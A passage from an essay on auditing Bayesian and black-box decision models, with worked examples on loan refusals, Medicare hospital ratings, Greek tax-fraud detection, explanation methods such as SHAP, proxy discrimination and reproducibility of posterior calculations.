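The same check works on the loan model, although the auditor has to refit the model or reweight the existing draws by the ratio of the new prior to the old. Suppose the lender's original prior was so wide that it hardly affected the result. A sceptical prior for the credit history coefficient, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.20, would move its posterior mean from −0.50 to −0.25. The contribution of the applicant's short history would fall from 0.30 to 0.15, and its interval would now include zero. The probability of default would fall only from 0.60 to 0.56. The refusal would stand, but the short credit history would become a doubtful reason for it, so an auditor should check the reasons as well as the decision.

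A wide prior is not necessarily neutral. For a customer whose predictors are all zero, the wide prior in the German credit model puts a probability of about 65% on a default risk below 1% or above 99%. Data from a thousand customers easily outweigh this prior, but similar priors on other coefficients can still affect estimates for a category with only a handful of people.

### Small hospitals and the national average

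Sometimes a model estimates part of its prior from the data, and a check that only varies the prior's numbers can then miss a fault in the prior. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has published death rates for individual hospitals on its Hospital Compare website. Its model for heart attack deaths is a logistic regression that combines a patient's risk factors with an effect for the hospital. The model assumes that all the hospital effects come from one normal distribution, so it pulls the estimate for a hospital with few patients towards the national average, much as the lender's 40-branch model shrank a small branch's adjustment.

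Some shrinkage is hard to avoid. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a hospital with two heart attack patients. Its observed death rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but the true rate at any hospital is very likely between 5% and 25%.

The problem is the value towards which the model shrinks each hospital's estimate. Most research finds that hospitals treating few heart attacks have higher death rates, even after adjustment for how ill their patients are. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, fitted Medicare's model to records from 4,289 hospitals, half of which had fewer than about 80 cases. The model gave small hospitals roughly average effects and attributed their extra deaths to sicker patients. George and colleagues ask whether this average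 rating is "a discovery or an assumption" and conclude that it is a mistake. No single small hospital has enough patients to contradict its rating, but as a group they clearly have a higher risk. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, had already found that the model underestimates how poorly low-volume hospitals typically perform.

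The width of the posterior does not show whether an estimate was shrunk towards the wrong value, as the lender's small branch illustrates. Shrinkage towards zero reduced its adjustment from 0.80 to 0.29. If small branches actually average 0.50, shrinking towards that figure would give 0.61 instead. The posterior standard deviation is 0.24 in both cases, provided branches vary equally around either target.

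Medicare's model gave every hospital the same target, a fault that a routine prior sensitivity check would probably have missed. George and colleagues put deliberately neutral priors on the average and spread of the hospital effects, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.9994 with those from the software Medicare used. An auditor who varied only those priors could have concluded that the ratings were robust. George and colleagues replaced the shared target with one that depends on a hospital's volume, nursing staff, medical residents and ability to perform cardiovascular procedures.

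Medicare asked a committee of statisticians, Ash and colleagues, to examine complaints about its models, including that they masked the performance of small hospitals. The committee defended shrinkage, judged the existing approach effective, and made it a top priority to evaluate shrinkage targets that depend on hospital characteristics. But it declined to endorse using patient volume as one of them. The estimate for a good small hospital would be pulled towards the average of a poor group, and a hospital may have few patients because its quality was poor in the past. The apparent effect of volume may also come from inadequate adjustment for patients' illnesses. An auditor cannot settle these questions by reading the posterior, since they concern causes and fairness.

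The stakes are higher for readmissions because Congress required Medicare to penalise hospitals with more readmissions within 30 days than a national model predicts. At the time of the committee's report, any ratio of actual to predicted readmissions above 1.0 incurred a penalty. Ash and colleagues objected that this rule ignored uncertainty. A hospital with 11 readmissions where the model predicted 10 received the same penalty as one with 110 where it predicted 100. If both had a true ratio of 1.1, the large hospital would incur a penalty most of the time, while the small one would often avoid one by chance.

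The penalty rule discarded useful information in the posterior. The committee proposed instead basing the penalty on the posterior probability that a hospital's true ratio exceeds 1.0. On a rough calculation without shrinkage, this probability is 62% for the small hospital and 83% for the large one. Medicare could penalise only hospitals above a chosen probability, or scale each hospital's penalty to its probability.

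The proposal would still depend on the shrinkage target. Suppose true ratios vary around the target with a standard deviation of 0.1. The small hospital's probability of exceeding 1.0 is then 53% if the target is 1.0 and 85% if the target is a similar-hospital average of 1.1. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress later required Medicare to compare hospitals with others that have a similar share of patients who also qualify for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. The penalty still depends on the estimated ratio and not on a posterior probability.

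In *Quality of Quality Measurement*, Glance, Li and Dick (2016) found through simulations that the share of poorly performing hospitals detected and the share of false alarms both depended heavily on the model specification and the number of cases. The models were highly accurate for hospitals that performed very poorly and had very many cases, but these are also the easiest to identify without a model.

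### When more data make the error look certain

Collecting more data is the usual way to reduce a prior's influence, but it does not correct an equation of the wrong form. Suppose a lender's only input is debt-to-income, which takes the values −1, 0 and 1, each for a third of its borrowers. The true default rates at these values are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.30. The rate is high at the lowest value as well as the highest because many people with little debt have never managed to get credit. The lender fits a logistic regression with one slope for debt-to-income.

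With a single slope, predicted risk can only rise, fall or stay flat as debt increases. Since the true pattern is symmetrical, the best-fitting slope is zero, and the model gives everyone a default probability of 0.23. The 95% credible interval for the slope runs from about −0.18 to 0.18 with 1,000 past loans, and from −0.018 to 0.018 with 100,000. An auditor reading the second posterior would see overwhelming evidence that debt has no effect, when the risk at either end of the debt range is actually triple the risk at average debt. With a cut-off of 0.20, the lender would refuse everyone, including people with average debt, whose true risk is 0.10.

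As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the parameter values, among those the equation allows, that bring the model closest to the truth as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The interval narrows in proportion to one over the square root of the number of loans, even if the closest available model is badly wrong. Averaging over several models helps if one of them allows a curve, but it accounts only for uncertainty among the models included.

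An auditor can look for this kind of fault with a posterior predictive check. The auditor draws a set of parameters from the posterior, uses it to simulate outcomes for the same borrowers, and repeats this many times. The auditor then compares some feature of the simulated data with the same feature of the real data. If the real value lies far outside the simulated range, the model cannot reproduce that feature.

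The result depends on which feature the auditor chooses. In the example with 1,000 loans, about 233 borrowers defaulted, and the simulated totals also centre on 233. The model passes this check because its intercept adjusts to match the overall default rate. But among the 333 borrowers with average debt, about 33 defaulted, while most simulations produce between 60 and 95. This second check reveals the fault, but an auditor would run it only if they thought to group the borrowers by debt.

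Ash and colleagues recommend such checks for Medicare's hospital models and suggest comparing the observed spread between hospitals with the simulated spread. That comparison might miss the problem with small hospitals because it does not sort hospitals by volume. The check also uses the same data to fit and test the model, so it tends to understate how poorly the model fits.

George and colleagues used a more demanding test. They fitted their models to two years of admissions and made predictions for the following six months. Separately, they compared matched patients at different types of hospital in the later data, without using the model, and checked whether the model's individual predictions added up to the same result. This test suits auditors because it concerns the advice people would follow without a model. An auditor need not reject a model for an error that hardly affects its recommendations,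 such as one in the exact shape of a distribution's tails. Predictions that contradict sound general advice are a much stronger reason to distrust a model.

A black box has an advantage over the simple Bayesian model in the debt example. Boosted trees fitted to the same loans would detect the higher risk at both ends of the debt range, and plotting SHAP values against debt would show it. An auditor could therefore fit a flexible model to check the Bayesian one, even if the lender never uses a flexible model for decisions.

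### Frauds that nobody recorded

Posterior predictive checks compare a model with the collected data, so they cannot reveal what is missing from them. Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) tried to model the missing part in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They studied 550 firms in the Greek energy market that the tax authority had prioritised for inspection. Inspectors had confirmed violations at 37. Some of the other 513 had passed an inspection and others had never been inspected, so the lack of a confirmed violation did not show that a firm was honest.

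The model gives each firm a probability of fraud, p, based on 13 measurements and three networks of relationships between firms. It also has a nondetection rate η, the probability that a fraudulent firm goes unrecorded:

Pr(recorded fraud) = (1 − η) × p

The posterior mean of η is 0.137, with a 5% to 95% interval from 0.029 to 0.277. The model estimates that about five frauds among the 513 firms remain undetected, with an 80% interval from 0 to 8.

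These figures depend on the assumption that every fraudulent firm has the same chance of going unrecorded. That is doubtful, because inspectors choose whom to visit and some frauds are easier to hide. Also, the data alone cannot separate η from p. If inspectors record fraud at 8% of firms of a certain kind, the true rate could be 8% with perfect detection or 16% with half the frauds missed.

To separate the two, Bourazas and colleagues assume that some firms are almost certain to be fraudulent. Suppose inspectors recorded fraud at 86% of the most suspicious firms. η would be 0.14 if all of those firms were fraudulent, but 0.04 if only 90% were. In the Greek data, every posterior draw contained at least one firm with a fraud probability above 0.99. Bourazas and colleagues point out that this is compatible with their assumption but does not verify it, since the probabilities come from the same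 model.

They also tested what happens when the assumption of equal detection fails. In one set of simulations, 45 of 400 artificial firms were fraudulent and 15 of those went unrecorded, so the true η was one-third.

| How frauds went unrecorded | Average estimate of η (true value 0.333) | Share of 80% intervals containing the true value | Estimated hidden frauds (true number 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
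| At random, as the model assumes | 0.187 | 47% | 7.0 |
| Least suspicious frauds most likely to be missed | 0.130 | 2% | 4.5 |

The estimate was too low even when the assumption held, although in an easier set of simulations the intervals contained the true value 87% of the time. When the assumption failed, the estimate was even lower. Underestimation is the worst error for an auditor, because the authority would appear to be catching more fraud when its inspectors were missing the best-hidden cases.

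The ranking of firms held up much better, with the AUROC falling only from 0.948 to 0.906. Of the six highest-ranked firms with no recorded violation in the Greek data, the tax authority had independently reinspected two and found both noncompliant. It selected the other four for follow-up. The posterior therefore seems useful for deciding which firms to inspect, but an official who quoted the 0.137 as a measure of the authority's success would be relying on the weaker part of the model.

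Bourazas and colleagues also varied the priors. Across 13 settings on simulated data where the true η was one-third, the average estimate ranged from 0.15 to 0.29, while the order of the firms changed little. On the Greek data, removing the part of the model that captures broad patterns lowered η from 0.137 to 0.105 and the expected number of hidden frauds from 5.25 to 3.24. Both versions are Bayesian, but neither version's interval accounts for uncertainty about which one to use.

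### Loans that nobody made

The problem is harder for lenders. A tax authority can go back and inspect a firm, but a lender never sees whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call such outcomes selective labels, because an earlier decision determined which ones can be observed.

Suppose 1,000 people with two missed payments applied to the lender, and 400 of them would have defaulted if given a loan. Loan officers interviewed them all and approved the 200 who seemed most reliable, of whom 40 defaulted. A model trained on the approved loans, without data from the interviews, would estimate a default rate of about 0.20 for people with two missed payments, with a 95% credible interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.26. More loans chosen in the same way would narrow the interval around 0.20. If the lender replaced the interviews with the model, it would approve far riskier people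 than the posterior implied.

A posterior predictive check would not detect this, because the simulated borrowers would resemble the approved ones. Without any assumption about the 800 refused applicants, the data show only that the default rate for the whole group is between 4% (if none of the 800 would have defaulted) and 84% (if all of them would have). The credible interval is much narrower because the model assumes that refused applicants behave like approved ones with the same inputs. That assumption can be reasonable if the officers used only information in the file and approved at least some applicants of every kind.

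An auditor can vary this assumption in the same way as a prior. If refused applicants would have defaulted twice as often as approved ones, the group's default rate would be 0.36 instead of 0.20. The lender could get stronger evidence by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and recording how many default, though it would lose money on those defaults.

### Are written assumptions enough?

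Bayesians can reply that every model depends on assumptions like these, and that theirs are at least written down. The fraud model supports this reply. A conventional classifier trained on the Greek records would usually treat the 513 firms without a recorded violation as honest. Bourazas and colleagues show that this amounts to setting η to zero, which is a stronger assumption than the Bayesian model makes, and it goes unstated. The Bayesian model includes an explicit term for missed frauds, so the researchers could give it a prior, vary that prior and simulate what happens when it is wrong.

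Medicare's model supports the reply less. Its assumption was public, which helped critics find the fault. But the formula specifies a normal distribution with a common mean, and readers have to work out that this makes a hospital with few patients look average. Publication also did not lead to a quick correction. Silber and colleagues criticised the model in 2010, and Medicare was still using it when George and colleagues wrote their paper.

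A written model also does not show what its designers left out. Medicare's formula did not include hospital volume, and the lender's does not include the 800 refused applicants. An auditor can find such omissions only by knowing how hospitals differ or how the lender used to choose its borrowers. The advantage of having a written model is not specific to Bayesian methods either. Compared with a conventional logistic regression, the Bayesian version adds only a stated prior, and the prior was not the problem in the examples about debt and refused applicants.

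SHAP and LIME would not fill these gaps either. Applied to the model trained on approved loans, SHAP would correctly show how much two missed payments add to the score, but that amount would be too low for the same reason the coefficient is. Whether the lender provides a posterior or a post-hoc explanation, the auditor also needs a record of how the past loans got into the data, including how many people the lender refused and what its officers knew about them.

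## From posterior to decision: costs, reasons and causes

Suppose the lender's prior, equation and loan records are all sound, so that 0.60 is a good estimate of the refused applicant's probability of default. The posterior still doesn't contain the cut-off the lender needs to turn that estimate into a refusal, or the choice of whom to compare the applicant with, which anyone explaining the refusal has to make.

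### Where the cut-off comes from

Let G be the lender's gain on a repaid loan and L its loss on a default. If the applicant defaults with probability p, approving the loan brings an expected profit of

(1 − p) × G − p × L

Refusing brings nothing, so the lender should approve if this amount is above zero, which rearranges to

p < G/(G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 4, the cut-off is 0.20. Approving the applicant would lose the lender 2.0 on average, so the lender refuses. If the lender could recover most of the money after a default, for example by selling a car that secures the loan, L might be only 0.5. The cut-off would then be 0.67 and approval would earn 0.10 on average, so the lender would approve the same applicant with the same posterior.

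An auditor can also work backwards from the cut-off to the costs it implies. A cut-off of 0.20 makes sense only if a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. If the lender's accounts show that a default costs only twice what a repaid loan earns, the cut-off should be 0.33, and the lender is turning away profitable customers whose probability of default is between 0.20 and 0.33.

Outside lending, how bad one error is relative to the other is often a value judgement, which data about claimants cannot settle. Leonelli's hypothetical benefit claimant had a 0.87 probability of being eligible. An agency that considers it nine times as bad to pay an ineligible person as to refuse an eligible one should pay only above 0.90, so it would refuse this claimant. An agency that considers the two errors equally bad should pay above 0.50, so it would pay the same claimant.

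The formula uses only the predictive probability, so the width of the credible interval does not affect the decision. A lender might reasonably want to be more cautious, because an error in one coefficient affects all similar borrowers and the losses would not average out. It could approve only when the posterior gives at least a 95% chance that p is below 0.20. Take an applicant whose log-odds have a mean of −1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The predictive probability is 0.17, so the lender would approve on expected profit. But the chance that p is below 0.20 is only about 75%, so the cautious lender would refuse. An auditor therefore needs the whole decision rule, not just the 0.20 threshold. The cautious rule does show one use for a posterior, since a lender could not apply it with a model that gives no measure of uncertainty.

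SHAP values for a score leave out the cut-off too, but an analyst can apply SHAP to the decision itself, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. In the loan example, either the applicant's debt or the missed payments alone would raise the reference person's probability above the 0.20 cut-off. The short credit history does not change the decision, either alone or combined with the other inputs. SHAP therefore assigns 0.5 to debt, 0.5 to missed payments and 0 to credit history. Credit history contributed 0.30 on the log-odds scale, so it raised the score without affecting the refusal. An auditor could also work this out from the coefficients and the cut-off.

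### Fixed rules and overrides

A lender may also apply fixed rules, such as the address blacklist in the earlier example, and may let its staff overrule the model. Here SHAP can do better than the posterior over the coefficients, which doesn't show that a blacklist exists. If the analyst runs SHAP on the whole decision program and includes the blacklist as a fourth input, it attributes one-third of the refusal each to debt, missed payments and the blacklist, because any one of them would have been enough. But SHAP reveals the blacklist only if the analyst knows to include it, and the one-third share understates the effect of a rule that would have stopped the loan at any score.

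Neither method can explain a decision in which a loan officer overruled the software. To find such cases, an auditor can recalculate every decision from the inputs, the posterior and the cut-off, and list those that differ from what the lender did. The auditor can then look for a recorded rule or override behind each difference. The auditor should also compare override rates. If officers approved 10% of the applicants the software had refused from one neighbourhood and 2% from another, the treatment would be unequal even if every score were correct. These checks also work on a black-box model if the auditor can rerun it.

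### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

To explain why the lender refused this applicant, an auditor has to compare the applicant with people the lender would have approved. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) applied this idea at the US bank Wells Fargo in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They adapted Baseline Shapley, which Sundararajan and Najmi proposed in 2020 as an alternative to SHAP. In their version, an analyst picks one reference point that the lender would approve, then divides the difference in log-odds between the applicant and that point among the inputs. This amounts to SHAP with a single reference person as the background data, so for the lender's linear model an auditor can calculate each input's share from the posterior once somebody has chosen the reference.

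Lenders commonly set the reference at or near the best value of every input, according to Nair and colleagues, who consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable. The nearest point that the lender would approve is the most helpful reference for the applicant, but it differs from person to person and depends on an estimated model.

Their illustration shows why the choice matters. They trained a neural network on 50,000 simulated credit card customers, set the cut-off at 0.25, and built the reference from the 75th percentile of each input. The reference's probability of default was 0.016, and one refused applicant's was 0.294, just above the cut-off. Baseline Shapley attributed about 60% of the gap between them to the age of the applicant's credit file and 31% to recent credit inquiries. But about 93% of that gap, measured in log-odds, lies on the approved side of the cut-off. The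 explanation therefore mostly describes how the applicant differs from an excellent customer, although an adequate customer would also have been approved.

Changing the comparison point similarly changes the leading reason in the loan example. Suppose applicants whom the lender barely approves have average debt and ten years of credit history, like the lender's comparison point, but have missed an average of 1.2 payments instead of 0.5.

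| Applicant compared with | Default probability of the comparison | Debt-to-income | Missed payments | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's comparison point | 0.12 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| People only just approved | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The leading reason is missed payments in the top row and debt in the bottom row, even though the applicant, the coefficients and the decision are the same in both.

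Agus Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo paper, and Denis Burakov measured how often this happens in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. They simulated credit files with a known formula for default risk, trained boosted trees on them, and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five runs, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 people chosen at random from those the model had only just approved. When they switched to the 50 whom the trees treated most like the applicant, the leading reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. Using the true risk formula instead of the trained model changed it for only about 7%. A posterior measures uncertainty about the fitted relationship, and in this simulation error in that relationship affected the leading reason much less than the choice of comparison group did.

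One applicant, chosen as a pronounced case, had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000. The random comparison group also used 53% of its credit on average, but only about half of its members had a recorded delinquency. Relative to this group, delinquency therefore contributed 1.87 to the applicant's log-odds and revolving credit contributed −0.07. Everyone in the more similar group had a delinquency, and average credit use was 27%. Relative to that group, delinquency contributed 0.61 and revolving credit contributed 1.14.

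Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for a reference close to the cut-off. A refusal notice has to explain why the lender refused an application that it might have approved, and applicants who want to improve need to know how they fell short of the standard for approval. This is a good argument against using an ideal customer as the reference, but it gives no reason to prefer either group in the simulation, since the model had only just approved everyone in both.

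The simulation study's main subject is a different measure, conditional weight of evidence. It is the change in the log-odds of default from learning one characteristic when the rest of the file is already known:

W = log-odds of default given the whole file − log-odds of default given the file without that characteristic

If 10% of people with an otherwise identical file default, and the characteristic raises this applicant's probability to 20%, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25. W is the logarithm of the ratio, 2.25, or 0.81. W excludes information that the rest of the file already supplies. Suppose half of the people with the loan applicant's debt and credit history have missed one payment and half have missed two. Their probabilities of default are 0.40 and 0.60, which average 0.50, or log-odds of 0. The applicant has missed two payments, which gives log-odds of 0.40, so W is 0.40. That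 is one-third of the 1.20 that missed payments contribute relative to the lender's comparison point.

The auditor cannot calculate W from the posterior over the coefficients alone, because the calculation also requires knowing how many payments similar people have missed. Ordinary SHAP values do not give W either. A weakness of W is that two inputs with the same information can both score near zero, as the two credit bureau scores in the earlier example would. Sudjianto and Burakov also say that W is neither a reason to give in a refusal notice nor the effect of changing the characteristic.

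### How certain is the order of the reasons?

Once someone has chosen the comparison, the posterior shows how certain the ranking of inputs is, which a single ranked list does not show. Relative to the lender's comparison point, missed payments outrank debt with a probability of about 0.87. An auditor can calculate such a probability for any model of this kind by ranking the contributions in every posterior draw and counting how often each input comes first. Debt comes first in about 13% of draws and credit history in almost none.

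The auditor should use the joint draws because the probability that a factor ranks first depends on the correlations between coefficients. With a correlation of −0.8 between the coefficients for debt and missed payments, the probability would fall from 0.87 to 0.80. It also depends on the comparison, and debt ranks first with a probability of about 0.91 relative to the people whom the lender only just approved. A high probability of ranking first is therefore not evidence that the lender chose the right comparison.

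The software calculated the score from a known posterior, and at the posterior means missed payments added more than debt. The 0.87 is the probability that missed payments would still contribute more with unlimited data on similar loans, which leaves a 13% probability that debt would. It does not measure doubt about what the software did. A notice that puts missed payments first describes the lender's calculation correctly, but an auditor who wants to know whether the order would hold in a larger dataset should treat the two reasons as close. This matters most if the lender gives only one reason.

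Ordinary SHAP values explain one fitted model, so they do not show this uncertainty. An analyst could show it by calculating SHAP values for every posterior draw. The posterior is a convenient source of these probabilities, but an analyst could also estimate them by refitting a non-Bayesian model to many resampled versions of the loan records and ranking the inputs each time.

### Coefficients and causes

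A coefficient describes differences between people. Among borrowers with the same debt and credit history, the 0.80 for missed payments means that the log-odds of default are 0.80 higher for each additional missed payment. It does not show that avoiding a missed payment would make a borrower less likely to default.

Suppose a simpler lender looks only at whether somebody missed a payment last year. Half of its borrowers have unstable incomes. Of these, 80% missed a payment and 30% go on to default. Of the borrowers with stable incomes, 20% missed a payment and 10% default. Missing a payment has no effect of its own on default, but the default rate is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 26% among people who missed one and 14% among the others. With a cut-off of 0.20, the lender refuses everyone who missed a payment and approves everyone else.

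If a borrower with an unstable income sets up automatic payments and never misses one, the model's estimate of default risk falls from 0.26 to 0.14 and the lender approves the loan, but the borrower's actual risk is still 0.30. An auditor can read the effect on the score from the coefficients, assuming that no other input changes, but needs a causal model to find the effect on default. SHAP doesn't give the effect on default either, because the "intervention" in its marginal version changes a model input without showing how the borrower's life would change.

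Advocates can reply that an analyst can answer the causal question with a Bayesian network if its arrows represent causes. To predict the effect of a change, the analyst deletes the arrows into the changed variable, fixes its value and recalculates. In the example, arrows run from income to missed payments and from income to default. If every borrower paid automatically, the analyst would delete the arrow from income to missed payments, and the network would correctly predict that 20% of borrowers still default. The scoring model would predict 14%.

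The prediction depends on the arrows being right. Another network could have a single arrow from missed payments to default, perhaps because late fees push people into insolvency. It would reproduce the rates of 26% and 14% exactly, but it would predict that automatic payments reduce defaults to 14%. If the lender doesn't record whether incomes are stable, its data fit both networks equally well. An auditor who started with a probability of 0.5 for each network would still have 0.5 for each after a million loans, as long as the default rates implied by the two networks' priors matched, both for people who missed payments and for people who didn't.

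The analyst must therefore assume, for reasons other than fit to the data, that the arrows point the right way and that the network includes every important common cause. The analyst must also specify what removes a missed payment, since automatic payments, debt forgiveness and the correction of an error in the file may affect default differently. The lender could test automatic payments by offering them to a random half of its borrowers and comparing the default rates.

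The assumptions are easier to defend in a benefits case like Leonelli's, where an auditor can check the arrows against the statute, than in lending, where no statute determines who defaults.

### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

If an applicant cares only about the lender's decision, the auditor can look for the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse it. This does not require a causal model of default. For the decision to be reversed, the applicant's log-odds have to fall by 1.79, from 0.40 to the cut-off at −1.39.

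No single realistic change is enough. Even with no missed payments, the log-odds would be −1.20 and the probability 0.23. Lengthening the credit history alone would take about 36 more years. If the average debt-to-income ratio is 30% and the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, the applicant would have to reduce theirs from 52.5% to below 8%.

The nearest point on the boundary depends on how one measures distance. If a standard deviation of debt, one missed payment and a decade of history count as equally large changes, the nearest point is at a debt-to-income value of 0.64, 0.86 missed payments and about 11 years of history. Nobody can have 0.86 missed payments, and the applicant would have to wait about seven years for the history, so the point is not useful just because it is nearest.

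Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, limit the search to changes that a person could make, which rules out a lower age, for example. An analyst lists the values an input could change to, along with any changes this would force in other inputs. The responsiveness score is the share of these changes that would lead to approval. The loan applicant's missed payments, the leading reason in the lender's original list, score zero because reducing them to one or none would not reverse the refusal by itself. Debt scores about 0.15 if every lower debt-to-income ratio counts equally.

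Cheon and colleagues found that such "reasons without recourse" were common. One test used data on 5,842 home-equity credit customers and a logistic regression that refused 56.1% of them. For each refused person, they listed the four inputs with the highest SHAP values. In 77.3% of the lists, no input could reverse the decision on its own, and with LIME the figure was 92.7%. Much of this was unavoidable, because 22.2% of the refused could not have gained approval through any possible change and another 36.8% would have had to change at least two inputs. For a further 18%, a single change would have worked, but the SHAP list omitted it. The SHAP results are also evidence against reading the coefficients, because a logistic regression's contributions equal its marginal SHAP values on the log-odds scale if both use the same averages.

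A linear model avoids some of the stranger results because it has one coefficient per input, so moving an input further in the helpful direction can never make the score worse. In a boosted-tree model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of their available credit who would have gained approval by cutting this to 66%, but not to 55%. Another would have gained approval only by earning less. The linear model avoids such results because of its form, whether or not it has a posterior.

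The posterior helps show how reliable the advice is. Suppose the applicant gets both missed payments removed from the file as errors and reduces debt to 1.1. The predictive probability of default is then about 0.19, and the current model approves the loan. But the posterior gives only about a 60% chance that the underlying probability of default is below 0.20. If the lender later refitted the model with much more data, the applicant could well be refused again. A search that uses only one fitted model would not reveal this risk.

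Interactions create a further conflict between explaining a score and helping someone change it. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of credit add 4 to the log-odds, but only in combination. Delinquency adds 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally, giving the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would remove the full 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

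Ranking inputs by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear as a reason. A posterior for a model with an explicit interaction term would at least show the auditor that the 4 depends on both factors, but it would not determine which reasons the lender should put on the notice.

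### Inputs that stand in for a protected trait

An input can act as a proxy for race or another protected trait even if the model does not use that trait. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for loans. In group A, 800 live in district 1 and 200 in district 2. In group B, 200 live in district 1 and 800 in district 2. The lender's model uses the district but not the group. Across both groups, 14% of applicants from district 1 would default, as would 26% of those from district 2. With a cut-off of 20%, the lender therefore approves everyone in district 1 and refuses everyone in district 2.

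At least two different patterns could lie behind these figures.

| Default rate | Group A, district 1 | Group A, district 2 | Group B, district 1 | Group B, district 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District only stands in for group | 10% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| District predicts default within each group | 14% | 26% | 14% | 26% |

If the lender had repayment data on all 2,000 people, the posterior for the district coefficient would be the same under either pattern, with a mean of about 0.77. The lender would approve 80% of group A and 20% of group B under both patterns. An auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to in order to tell the patterns apart. Adding group membership to the model would reduce the district coefficient to zero if district is only a proxy for group, and leave it at 0.77 if district predicts default within each group.

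If the auditor adds group membership as an input that the model ignores, conditional SHAP assigns it 0.018 of the 0.06 by which the probability of default for a group B applicant in district 2 exceeds the average. From this the auditor can see that group and district are linked, but can't tell which of the two patterns is present, because the figure is the same for both. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, similarly conclude from EU non-discrimination law that post-hoc explanations can't be the only safeguard for fair outcomes.

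Once the lender stops lending in district 2, it can no longer observe who would have repaid there. The auditor could still compare the approved borrowers in district 1. If district predicts default only because it is a proxy for group, 30% of the group B borrowers and 10% of the group A borrowers would default. Alone, these rates might suggest that the lender had been too generous to group B, although it had refused four out of five group B applicants. An auditor should therefore look at approval rates together with outcomes, preferably using data from before the lender introduced the rule.

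A readable model can produce large gaps between groups in practice. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, analysed 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. A logistic regression that excluded sensitive traits had a disparate-impact ratio of 0.67, meaning the disadvantaged group's rate of favourable decisions was 67% of the comparison group's. A neural network was more accurate but had a ratio of 0.58. Reweighting the training data raised the ratio to 0.85 and reduced the AUROC by only 0.011. These ratios could not have been calculated from coefficients or SHAP values without data on group membership, though they do not show which inputs acted as proxies.

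US lending law has recently moved away from such measures of effect. In a rule that took effect in July 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. CFPB (2026) presents this as a change to whether disparate impact can support a claim under the Act. NCLC, a consumer advocacy group that opposes the rule, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the Bureau still treats a neutral criterion as unlawful if a lender intends it as a proxy. Claims based on effects remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups have sued over the change.

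Lenders can still monitor outcomes by group, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary of the rule, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. But where the law depends on intent, an auditor also has to find out why the lender added the district to its model. A lender that wanted to keep out group B and one that only wanted to predict defaults could have the same posterior and the same SHAP values. Evidence of intent would have to come from emails, meeting notes and records of the model's development.

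## Can an outsider check the posterior?

An outsider can easily recalculate the refusal from the posterior, as in the loan example. The fourth premise therefore depends mostly on whether the outsider can also recalculate the posterior from the loan records.

### Repeating the calculation

A lender that wants outsiders to be able to repeat both calculations has to keep more than the model's equation.

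| What the lender keeps | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of the loan data, with a list of exclusions | The auditor can't tell a changed dataset from a faulty model |
| The code and the versions of its software libraries | Two programs can implement the same equation differently |
| The prior | The auditor has to guess part of the model |
| Sampler settings, such as the number of chains and their starting points | A failed run may look like a successful one |
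| The random seed | The auditor can match the result only approximately |
| The stored posterior draws | The auditor has to refit the model to rescore anyone |
| A scoring log with the inputs, model version, probability, cut-off and outcome | Nothing ties the posterior to a particular refusal |

A rerun with the same seed and identical software will usually reproduce every draw exactly. An auditor who lacks either needs to know how much two correct runs can differ, which depends on the effective sample size. A sampling algorithm typically makes each draw by moving a short way from the previous one, so neighbouring draws are similar and 4,000 of them carry less information than 4,000 independent draws. If the correlation between draws *k* steps apart is ρᵏ, the effective sample size of *n* draws is *n*(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). For 4,000 draws, that is 1,000 when ρ is 0.6 and about 40 when ρ is 0.98.

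The lender's coefficient for missed payments has a posterior mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.15. With an effective sample size of 1,000, the sampling error of the mean is 0.15/√1000, or about 0.005. Two correct runs should therefore differ by less than 0.013 in 95% of cases, and an auditor whose rerun gives 0.83 should suspect a different dataset, a different prior or a bug. With an effective sample size of 40, the tolerance would be about 0.07, and sampling error alone could explain the 0.83.

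The auditor also has to know whether the sampler reached the posterior at all. The usual check is to run several chains from different starting points and compare them with a statistic called R-hat:

R-hat = √{ [ (1 − 1/n) × W + V ] / W }

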